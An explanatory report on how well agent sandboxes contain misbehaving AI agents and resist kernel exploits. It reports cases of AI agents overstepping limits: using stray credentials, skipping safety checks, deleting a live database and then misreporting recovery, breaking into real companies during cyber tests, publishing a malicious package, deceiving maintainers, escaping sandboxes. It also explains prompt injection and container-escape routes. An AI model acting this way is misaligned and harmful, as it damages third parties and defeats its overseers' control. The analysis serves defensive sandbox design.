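# How strong agent sandboxes are against misbehaving agents and against attackers with kernel exploits

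## What an agent sandbox is and the two jobs it does

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. With a command line, for example, it runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent's code can read, change and contact. The word comes from systems security, where a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins of physical equipment and supervised trials. Only the security sense concerns whether an agent can get out.

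People put agents in sandboxes because nobody can list in advance what an agent will do. Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* contrasts agents with traditional software, which follows predetermined paths. An agent generates its actions from its goal and context, so a file or web page it reads can change what it does next.

An operator can respond by supervising the agent, approving or blocking each action as it comes, but supervision quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission requests. Auto mode hands most of those approvals to a second model, which still let through 17% of a small set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic would make auto mode the default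 for new sessions in most plans from 14 August 2026. The alternative is containment, which Anthropic describes as controlling what the agent is able to do. A sandbox contains an agent by applying the same limits whether or not a person or model has understood the command.

### A failing test, from the command line down

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent lists the project's files, opens the test, edits a function, installs a missing package and runs the test again. Each command starts a process, which is a running program with its own share of memory. A process cannot reach the disk or the network directly, so it makes a request, known as a system call, to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and the permissions of every program. When the process makes a system call to open the test file, the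 kernel checks whether it has permission, then opens the file or returns an error.

If the agent runs directly on the developer's laptop, its processes usually have the developer's permissions, so they can open the developer's passwords and photographs as well as the test.

The developer can instead start the agent in a container on the host, which is the machine, with its operating system, on which sandboxes run. A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. When the agent's process tries to open the photographs folder, the kernel returns a "no such folder" error. The same kernel also serves the developer's browser and mail.

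A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Software called a hypervisor creates the virtual machine and uses processor features to keep it separate from the host. When the agent asks to open the test file, the request goes to the guest kernel and never reaches the host's kernel.

An exploit uses a flaw in a program to gain powers that the program should have refused. A kernel exploit does this to a kernel. This can be severe inside a container, because the flawed kernel also enforces the container's limits. It can result in an escape, which is access to the host or another sandbox from inside a sandbox.

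Agents also start from a better position than most intruders. An outside attacker must first get code running on the target, and much of conventional security aims to prevent that. The operator of an agent grants it code execution inside the container by design, as *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the agent only has to escape.

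### The two jobs

Suppose the agent decides that old database files are making the test fail, and it runs a command to delete a folder outside the project. In a properly configured container that folder does not exist, so the command fails and the agent tries something else. Here the sandbox has done the job of accident containment, which is to limit the damage from actions that are not directed at the sandbox itself.

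Now suppose the package the agent installs carries a kernel exploit. If the host's kernel has the flaw that the exploit targets, the host can be compromised even when the container is configured perfectly. Adversary resistance is a sandbox's ability to withstand a person or system that searches for flaws in the sandbox itself.

An agent sandbox must block ordinary actions that its boundary forbids, and it must also withstand a person or program trying to exploit a flaw in the boundary itself. Success at the first job depends on whether the operator set the limits in the right places, while success at the second depends on how many flaws remain in the code that enforces those limits and how hard they are to find.

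Red Hat (2026), the Linux company, described two cases that came to light in 2026, one of each kind. In the first, attackers could manipulate agents in automated build systems into leaking secrets. In the second, a kernel flaw let unprivileged processes attack the system with a very short, fully reliable script. Red Hat concluded that no single sandbox technology handles both.

The leaked secrets also show that the test has a third possible answer, which is that the boundary permits the harmful action. If the developer places cloud credentials inside the sandbox and leaves the network open, sending those credentials to a stranger breaks no rule that the sandbox enforces. Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandbox products for a security vendor in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* They write that a microVM (a small, fast virtual machine) that holds cloud credentials is not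 meaningfully safer than a container that holds the same credentials. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, distinguishes a sandbox's south boundary, towards the host, from its north boundary, towards the internet and other machines. A separate kernel strengthens the south boundary but does little for the north, where the network rules and the choice of what to put inside the sandbox matter more.

Configuration mistakes are somewhat hard to classify with this test, because an operator who starts a container with far too many privileges means to forbid access to the host but in fact allows it. Marchand and colleagues count such cases as escapes, together with kernel flaws. It seems more useful to count them as failures of accident containment, since an agent can reach the host by accident with ordinary commands, even if the code has no flaws.

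### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's account of auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will do. For example, an agent fixing a test might clear a database because it thinks the database is a private copy, when the whole team uses it.

An over-eager agent, by contrast, understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's internal incident log has several examples. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Another failed a safety check before a deployment and retried with an option that skipped the check.

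In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or the output of a tool, to get the agent to do what the attacker wants. The attacker could hide the instructions in a comment in the source code of the failing test.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment before release. This is a developer's statement about its own products, so it deserves limited weight.

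Over-eagerness is the best-measured cause. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks that a careful agent could finish without overstepping, and ran about 7,500 trials on four coding agents. One task was a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish and one was the only copy of some production credentials, which three of the four agents deleted. The three agents that seldom ask before acting (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model. OpenHands, which stops to ask, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. On matched tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not specify what it could touch, and in none when the prompt did.

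*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with more combinations of agent and model, found over-eager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs. It steered trials towards the tasks that most often provoked the behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday work, but it suggests that the behaviour is easy to provoke without an attacker.

### Why the cause does not settle the method

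Mistakes, over-eagerness, injection and misalignment can each lead to either method, so the cause doesn't determine whether the sandbox has to contain an accident or resist an adversary. The cases below are illustrations based on the failing test.

| Cause | By an ordinary action | By an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Deletes a shared database, taking it for a private copy | Runs a published exploit against the host, taking the host for a practice target |
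| Over-eagerness | Uses a password it came across to get past a login error | Breaks through a network block to fetch a missing package |
| Prompt injection | Sends the project's keys to an outside address | Installs a package that carries the attacker's kernel exploit |
| Aims of its own | Turns off logging so that nobody sees its later steps | Searches the kernel for a flaw in order to leave |

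*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) points to Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, for real cases of one of the less obvious cells, injection that ends in an exploit. A qualifying entry had to start from content that the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, and cross a real security boundary during normal use. Getting the model to say something forbidden did not count. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The flaws were in the agents' own software rather than in a kernel, but a kernel exploit could be reached from planted text by the same route.

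As an example of an exploit without hostile intent, Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He calls the intrusion inadvertent, but the agents found and used a chain of vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and reach the internet. Qu and colleagues treat over-eagerness and sandbox escape as separate problems, which makes sense for a benchmark that has to score one thing at a time. In practice, an over-eager agent might also escape its sandbox.

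Several authors therefore leave motive out of the design. Anthropic responds to all four causes by blocking the action. Prasakis calls the reason an agent turns hostile "immaterial" and assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who has hijacked a model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action. Even if agents are not adversaries, as is commonly claimed, they may still use an exploit, because the claim is only about why agents misbehave.

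### Where the problem comes from

The problem is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data can stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a temporary file that its owner can open, or encode a few bits in the bill. It might also vary its load on the machine so that another program can detect the pattern in the system's performance. Lampson called this last kind of path, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

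Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, meaning the confined program calls no other program. He judged this sufficient but "quite impractical". His workable rule was that any program the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The supervisor, roughly today's kernel, cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and Lampson warned that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write. Containers also depend on a trusted kernel. Kernel exploits attack the sandbox's other job, which is to keep an untrusted program away from data it has no right to touch. Lampson assumed designers already knew how to do this well enough.

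In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered how to contain a future AI system of human ability or beyond, which might hack its way out, deceive its testers or persuade someone to release it. They wanted to use containment for testing while researchers developed better safety properties, but did not think it could keep such a system safe permanently. They searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws within the previous two years. They recommended layering different kinds of mechanisms so that one flaw would not compromise the whole system.

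They also graded containment by how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate. Heavy containment, such as a data centre in a very inaccessible place or a system that can answer only a few yes/no questions, was for cases where the AI might be able to use any conceivable exploit. Software sandboxes, firewalls and virtual machines counted as light containment, which they thought unlikely to hold a superintelligent system but still worth having for weaker ones. Nearly every agent sandbox in use today would count as light containment.

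### The ladder of boundaries

Present-day boundaries form a rough ladder, in order of how little the agent shares with the machine it might damage:

- A container isolates the agent's processes but leaves them on the host's own kernel.
- A user-space kernel is a program that answers most of a sandbox's system calls itself, so that few reach the host's kernel.
- A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few simulated devices, which lets it start fast and expose little to attack.
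- Separate hardware puts the agent on a physical machine of its own, away from anything worth protecting.

*The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, by Unikraft, which sells the technology, ranks virtual machines as the strongest widely available form of isolation. But *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes how an AI model escaped from a security researcher's ordinary virtual machine three times. Docker, the company behind the most familiar container software, now recommends containers for lightweight packaging and microVMs for autonomous software that needs broad powers and that the user cannot trust with the host, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*.

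Marchand and colleagues observe that the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or user-space kernels, while much of the open-source agent software and the tooling on developers' own machines relies on standard Docker containers. Many developers use no sandbox at all. In Prasakis's informal survey, mostly of his own professional and university contacts, 68 of 80 respondents used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran them in any sandbox.

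## Which agent failures an ordinary container stops

Docker and similar tools build a container from several Linux kernel features. Each feature handles a different kind of request, and an operator can loosen any of them separately. Whether a container stops a particular mistake by an agent therefore depends on which feature handles the resulting request and how the operator has configured that feature.

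### What a request meets inside a container

The agent repairing the failing test mostly reads and writes files. Docker gives the processes in a container their own view of the file system, a tree of files built from an image, which is a read-only package of programs and libraries. Anything the agent writes goes into a temporary layer on top. If the agent deletes a system library, the kernel records the deletion in that layer and leaves the image unchanged. The deletion breaks the container, but the operator can start a fresh one from the same image. The agent could not find the photographs folder because the host's own files are not in the tree.

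The exception is a mounted folder, a real folder on the host's disk that the operator also makes available inside the container. Any changes the agent makes there change the real files. If the operator mounts the folder read-only, the agent's attempts to write fail with the error "read-only file system".

Namespaces apply the same idea to other resources. A namespace gives a group of processes its own list of resources, such as running programs or network connections (the private file tree relies on one too). With a process namespace, the agent can list only the programs in its own container. If it tries to stop the developer's mail program, the kernel returns "no such process". With a network namespace, the container has its own addresses. If a database on the laptop accepts connections only from the laptop itself, an agent that tries to connect gets "connection refused", because inside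 the container the address for "this machine" refers to the container. A network namespace doesn't restrict where traffic goes, though, and Docker's default settings connect the container to the internet.

A user namespace lets a process be the administrator inside a container and an ordinary user outside it. Docker leaves this off by default, so the administrator account in a container is also the host's administrator account, and only the container's other features restrict what it can do.

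Namespaces hide less than an operator might expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took some steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

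Control groups limit how much of the machine a container can use. If the agent's test loops forever, the kernel holds the container to its share of processor time, and the test keeps running slowly. If a program exceeds the memory limit, the kernel kills a process in the container. A script that keeps launching copies of itself eventually can't start any more and gets the error "resource temporarily unavailable". But Docker doesn't limit memory or processor time unless the operator sets a limit, so a runaway process in a default container can still freeze the whole machine. Control groups don't cap disk space, so an agent that writes an endless log can fill the host's disk unless the operator sets a separate quota.

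On a traditional Unix system, the administrator account, called root, can do anything. Linux divides that power into about 40 capabilities, such as setting the clock, loading new code into the kernel or reconfiguring the network. Docker lets root in a container keep only 14 of them. An agent running as root can install software inside its container, but if it tries to set the machine's clock, the kernel returns "operation not permitted".

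The last part is the system-call filter, seccomp, which checks each request before the kernel acts on it. Docker's default filter refuses around 44 of the more than 300 system calls, and ordinary programs never use most of those it refuses. The filter can check a request's type and the simple numbers passed with it, but it can't read the name of the file requested, so it can't allow the agent to open one file and forbid another. It adds little protection against accidents, since many of the calls it refuses also need a capability that the container lacks. It helps more against kernel exploits, because a program can't reach a flaw in a system call that the filter refuses. Kubernetes, the most common software for running containers across many machines, applies no filter unless the operator turns one on.

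### Five accidents and the conditions on each protection

| What the agent does | What stops it | What happens | When the protection holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong directory | File-system view | A host directory isn't there to delete, and a directory in the image comes back with a fresh container | The directory is not in a writable mounted folder |
| Starts a runaway process | Control groups | The kernel slows it, kills it or refuses it new processes | The operator has set limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes |
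| Installs a package that damages the system | File-system view | The package overwrites the container's libraries and leaves the host's alone | The operator discards the container afterwards |
| Reads another project's secrets | File-system view and namespaces | The other project's files and processes do not appear | Each project has its own container, with no shared folders or stored logins |
| Changes system settings | Capabilities, and read-only access to kernel settings | "Operation not permitted" or "read-only file system" | The operator has not given the container extra privileges or the host's own network |

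The row on packages covers only packages that break things. A package can also run a script during installation with the agent's permissions, which lets the script read whatever the agent can read. Deleting the container afterwards repairs the libraries, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a key the script stole.

A container with sensible settings handles all five accidents well, even if nobody predicted them. But those settings are harder to keep than they look, because an agent in an empty container with no network can't do much work.

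### Harm that needs no escape

An agent repairing a test needs write access to the project, and it often needs a login and a network connection. The operator grants each of these on purpose.

A Fedora Magazine recipe runs Claude Code on a Python project in a microVM, and its author notes that a container would need a very similar setup. The recipe mounts the whole project folder with write permission, so if the agent garbles the project's files, it garbles the developer's own copy. Version control can restore earlier versions, but it usually keeps its history in the same folder, so a copy on another machine is safer.

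A writable folder also lets the agent change files that somebody will later use outside the sandbox. The project folder in the Fedora recipe contains the files that define the sandbox, so an agent could alter the limits that will apply the next time the developer starts it. An agent could also alter any build script in the folder that the developer runs on the host. The recipe keeps Claude Code's stored login in a volume (storage that outlives the container) with a fixed name, so every project that follows the recipe shares that volume unless the developer renames it. None of this is unusual or careless, and an operator can protect the sandbox's limits by mounting the files that define them read-only.

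Credentials let an agent act on machines outside its container. The Fedora author warns that agents on a work computer are very good at exploring production systems (the live ones that customers depend on) with the command-line tools and logins already there. A container hides the developer's logins, but the agent may need one to do its job, and the quickest solution is to pass in the developer's own. If that login has permission to delete a database table, the agent can delete it from inside the container. *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover only the task, with a person's approval for deletions and other sensitive actions.

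The best-known loss of this kind happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's service had connected the agent to the live database, so the agent didn't need to escape a sandbox to delete it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

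The Financial Times reported a similar case in February 2026. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI, saying they had given the engineer involved broader permissions than expected. In both accounts, the agent used permissions it had. Anthropic's internal incident log records a smaller case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared code server. These individual reports are little evidence of how common such losses are.

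An open network connection lets an agent affect people who have nothing to do with the project. On a rented cloud machine, it can also give the agent credentials that nobody meant to share, because many cloud providers run an internal service that issues the machine's credentials to programs on it, and a container can often reach that service unless the operator blocks it. Even ordinary web traffic can be unwelcome. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. A container that allows web traffic permits form submissions as well as package downloads.

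### Cyber evaluations on the live internet

The most serious documented harm through open networks occurred during tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an Israeli company, builds and runs such exercises for AI developers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that one of their models had broken into a real organisation's systems during an Irregular test.

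Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later reassessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

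Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for the fictional company's staff that included installing a package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

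Anthropic reports that none of the models deliberately tried to escape the test environment, and that they got into outside organisations' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. So no sandbox boundary broke, but those organisations' access controls failed.

The other developers describe similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model exploited a basic vulnerability in a real website whose address matched that of the fictional target, without using a zero-day or a sophisticated escape. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, identify Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta told them that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that it then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes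 Irregular as saying that the incident "did not involve a sandbox escape".

Google's cases date from May 2026 but became public only in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed a password in one test and found working credentials in public code repositories in two others. Google said that the model stopped each time and did no damage, so the company had not thought it necessary to disclose the cases publicly. Here too the internet connection was left open unintentionally, so the model could reach outside systems without breaking out of a sandbox.

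The total number of incidents is unclear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It attributes the issue to a single test scenario in which the fictional name matched a real domain. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular gave no total. Anthropic's first count was too low because its search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

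In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. In its reassessment, Anthropic withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

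An operator therefore can't rely on the model to notice an open connection and avoid it, although newer models seem to do better. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which ordinary network rules can do.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 that tested seven models on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. Across 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

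Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by a single agent. It tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, invented people to vouch for the code, and sent files to real developers to try to get them or their coding agents to run the files. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

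The agents ran in virtual machines, a stronger boundary than a container, and AISI reports that none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. The stronger boundary made no difference, because all 19 actions went through a connection that AISI had allowed. It also didn't keep the agents from influencing one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

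The instructions were part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI says some prompts wrongly led agents to think the exercise had no legitimate solution, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

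AISI and the companies give accounts that agree with one another and fit the methods the agents used, although each has some interest in saying that its sandboxes held. The Record likewise distinguishes the Irregular cases from OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which it calls a genuine sandbox escape.

### How misconfiguration removes the protection

An operator can also accidentally give an agent control of the host. The most direct way is Docker's "privileged" setting, which restores every capability, turns off the system-call filter and exposes the host's devices, including its disks. People typically use it when the default limits block something they need, such as access to specialised hardware or running containers inside a container. Root in a privileged container can change the host's files through ordinary requests to the kernel, because the settings allow them.

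An exposed management socket has the same effect indirectly. Docker's background service runs as root on the host and creates containers for any program that can reach its socket, a local connection point. Operators sometimes mount the socket inside an agent's container so that the agent can build and test its own containers. The service doesn't check whether a request comes from inside a sandbox, so even if the agent's container keeps all its default limits, the agent can request another container that has none.

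Smaller changes each remove one protection. If the container shares the host's network namespace, the agent can connect to the database that previously refused its connection. If it shares the host's process namespace, the agent can list the developer's other running programs. Mounting the developer's home folder to save time gives the agent access to the passwords and photographs again.

An agent can also use these openings by accident. If it runs out of disk space during a build and removes old containers through the management socket, it could delete other projects' stored data on the same host, believing the data belonged to its own project. An agent that is trying to escape can use these openings more easily than it can find a kernel flaw, and the models that Marchand and colleagues tested could use several openings of this kind.

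Operators can find all of these openings by reading a container's startup settings and close them by changing those settings, but a kernel flaw doesn't appear in any settings file.

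## Why a kernel exploit defeats a container

An attacker with a kernel exploit can take over the host even if the operator gets every one of those settings right. The host's kernel enforces the settings, and the exploit attacks the kernel itself.

### A container's limits are records in the kernel's memory

The kernel records each process's user, capabilities, namespaces and system-call filter. If the developer's photographs are on the same disk as the project, only these records and the code that checks them keep the agent from opening the photographs.

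The processor protects these records by running ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they can't touch the kernel's memory. It lifts the restriction only while the kernel's own code is running. A kernel exploit gets around this by making a request that the kernel handles wrongly, so that the kernel itself writes something it shouldn't. In the worst case, the attacker controls what the kernel writes and where, and can edit the record for the agent's process so that the process belongs to root, holds every capability and can reach the host's files. When the process tries to open the photographs folder again, the kernel checks the record as usual and opens the folder.

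Namespaces, capabilities and the system-call filter are separate protections against an agent that deletes the wrong directory, so one can hold where another is missing. But an attacker who controls the kernel can change all of them with the same exploit, because they are all entries in the kernel's memory. The kernel also keeps the records for every other container on the machine, so the attacker gets those too. On a server that runs containers for many customers, one exploit can expose all of their data.

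The US standards agency NIST also says in its container guidance that sharing a kernel always gives containers a larger surface for attacking one another than virtual machines have under a hypervisor. Blaxel's *What is container escape and how do you avoid it?* quotes this guidance. Blaxel has a reason to quote it because it sells microVM sandboxes, but NIST doesn't sell containers or hypervisors.

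Many kernel flaws give an attacker less than full control. Some only crash the machine, and others make an ordinary user root inside the container, where the remaining limits still apply. Announcements often describe a new flaw only as letting an attacker "gain root", so an operator needs to find out whether that means root in the container or on the host.

*Towards Improving Container Security* names three sources of container escapes: kernel bugs, misconfiguration and flaws in the container runtime, the program that sets containers up. The paper examined 59 runtime flaws and found nine public escape exploits, all of which worked because some part of the host had leaked into the container. Updating the runtime fixes such flaws but doesn't fix kernel bugs.

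### What hardening can and can't do

A kernel flaw threatens a sandbox only if something inside the sandbox can make the kernel run the faulty code. Linux supports many devices, file systems and network protocols, and an agent repairing a test needs very few of them. Hardening a container means blocking access to as much of the rest as possible. A stricter system-call filter does this. Dropping capabilities or running the agent as an ordinary user does too, because only administrators can use some kernel code. A security module adds rules that apply even to root. SELinux, the module in Red Hat's systems, labels every process and file and uses those labels to block any access that its policy doesn't allow.

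Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the flaw CVE-2026-72018 can make a process root only if the process already has the capability to administer the network. Docker withholds that capability by default, so an agent in a default container can't use the flaw, though an agent in a privileged container might.

User namespaces limit what a container's root account can do on the host. They also carry a risk, because a process that creates a new one becomes an administrator within it and can then reach kernel code that is normally closed to ordinary users. Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* recommends blocking the system call that creates these namespaces, and says this prevents many exploits.

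Hardening can't cut off everything, because the agent still needs files, memory and usually a network connection, and the code that provides them has flaws too. Exploiting GhostLock, a flaw that dates from 2011, requires no special privileges, only the routine requests that programs use to coordinate their threads. Blocking those requests would break much ordinary software. Nebula Security, which discovered the flaw, says its exploit escapes containers and works 97% of the time, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*. Callahan's *RefluXFS* describes a nine-year-old flaw in a Linux file system that reportedly gets past every standard hardening measure. Even virtual machines rely on some of the host kernel's code, and PwnEscape, covered in Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, was a flaw in the networking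 part of that code.

The filter and the security module also run inside the kernel they protect, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can switch them off. Edera, which sells an alternative to shared kernels, says these measures are meaningful defences before exploitation but that none can restore isolation afterwards. That argument holds despite Edera's commercial interest, because it follows from where the checks run. But it doesn't establish how often attackers take over the kernel.

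### How many exploits worked from inside a container

The best-known measurement, *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), is now eight years old. In October 2017, Lin, Lei and colleagues collected 400 recent Linux exploits from a public database and kept 223 that might work against containers. They then tested 88 typical ones, all of which worked on an ordinary Linux machine, and found that 50 (56.82%) still worked from inside a Docker container with default settings.

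That percentage covers all 88 exploits, so it is not an escape rate. Many of them attacked a web application or a server program, and an exploit like that can succeed without leaving the container. The 37 exploits that tried to gain root privileges are more relevant, and 11 of them (about 30%) broke the container's isolation and succeeded.

Capabilities, the system-call filter and security modules did more to stop the other 26 exploits than namespaces and control groups did. Lin and colleagues also found that these protections depend on one another. Giving a container too many capabilities, for instance, could make a strict system-call filter ineffective. All 11 successful exploits ended by making the kernel give root credentials to the attacker's process, the change of records described above. The researchers built a guard for that step that stopped all 11 with negligible slowdown.

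These results come from 2017 kernels and Docker settings, so the 30% isn't a reliable estimate for a present-day host. Most of the exploits were also written for ordinary Linux machines, and an attacker who adapted them to containers might have succeeded more often.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms* (2024), Haq, Nguyen and colleagues used 51 real vulnerabilities to test tools that watch a container for unusual behaviour. They judged existing defences ineffective against current attacks and found that the detection tools raised too many false alarms to be practical. An operator therefore can't count on a monitor to make up for a weak boundary. The study gives no newer figure for how often kernel exploits escape.

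### The kernel flaws of 2026

The table lists four examples, all from 2026, of the flaws operators now have to deal with. Severity scores run from 0 to 10. They come from The Hacker News (2026) for Copy Fail, merginit's *Dirty Frag* (a post on a small blog) for Dirty Frag, TechRadar's *Another major Linux security issue uncovered* for Fragnesia, and the vulnerability database entry OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) for the last. "Mainline" is the kernel project's main version, which distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat use to prepare their own.

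| Flaw | Class | Effect | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Page-cache write | An ordinary user becomes root | 7.8 | In mainline on 1 April |
| Dirty Frag | Two page-cache writes used together | An ordinary user becomes root | 7.8 | Complete in mainline on 11 May |
| Fragnesia | Page-cache write | An ordinary user becomes root | 7.8 | Patch released on 13 May |
| CVE-2026-72018 | Out-of-bounds write (past the end of a block of memory) | A process that can administer the network becomes root | 7.8 | July |

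The kernel keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading the disk again. It can give the same copy of a file to every process that reads it, including processes in different containers. A page-cache write flaw lets a process change a copy it only has permission to read. The kernel then shares the altered copy with other programs, so the attacker doesn't have to edit the kernel's records directly.

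Copy Fail attracted the most attention. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* calls it the worst Linux vulnerability in years, partly because one unmodified exploit works on most major distributions. The exploit doesn't change files on disk, so tools that check them for tampering find nothing. Kubernetes's strictest standard profile and the default system-call filter don't block it, although a custom filter can. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on 1 May that a working exploit was in circulation, and The Hacker News later reported active attacks.

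Dirty Frag and Fragnesia followed within two weeks. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* reports that Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, said a patch for one of its two flaws had "accidentally activated" Fragnesia. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* notes that the Dirty Frag patches don't fix Fragnesia, but that disabling the affected kernel modules protects against both. Ubuntu's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* also recommends disabling the modules and lists every Ubuntu release as affected.

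All four flaws score 7.8 partly because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-72422* (2026) describes another kernel flaw with the same ratings for difficulty and damage as CVE-2026-72018, but this flaw scores 9.8 because an attacker can use it over a network and without an account. An agent already has its operator's permission to run code on the machine, so the 7.8 score understates the risk to an agent sandbox.

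### Why 5,976 entries are not 5,976 exploits

Cybernews also reports that Depthfirst, an AI security company, counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026 and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary. These are entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list that gives each reported flaw an identifier such as CVE-2026-72018. Cybernews gives no breakdown, but the total is plausible as a count of entries.

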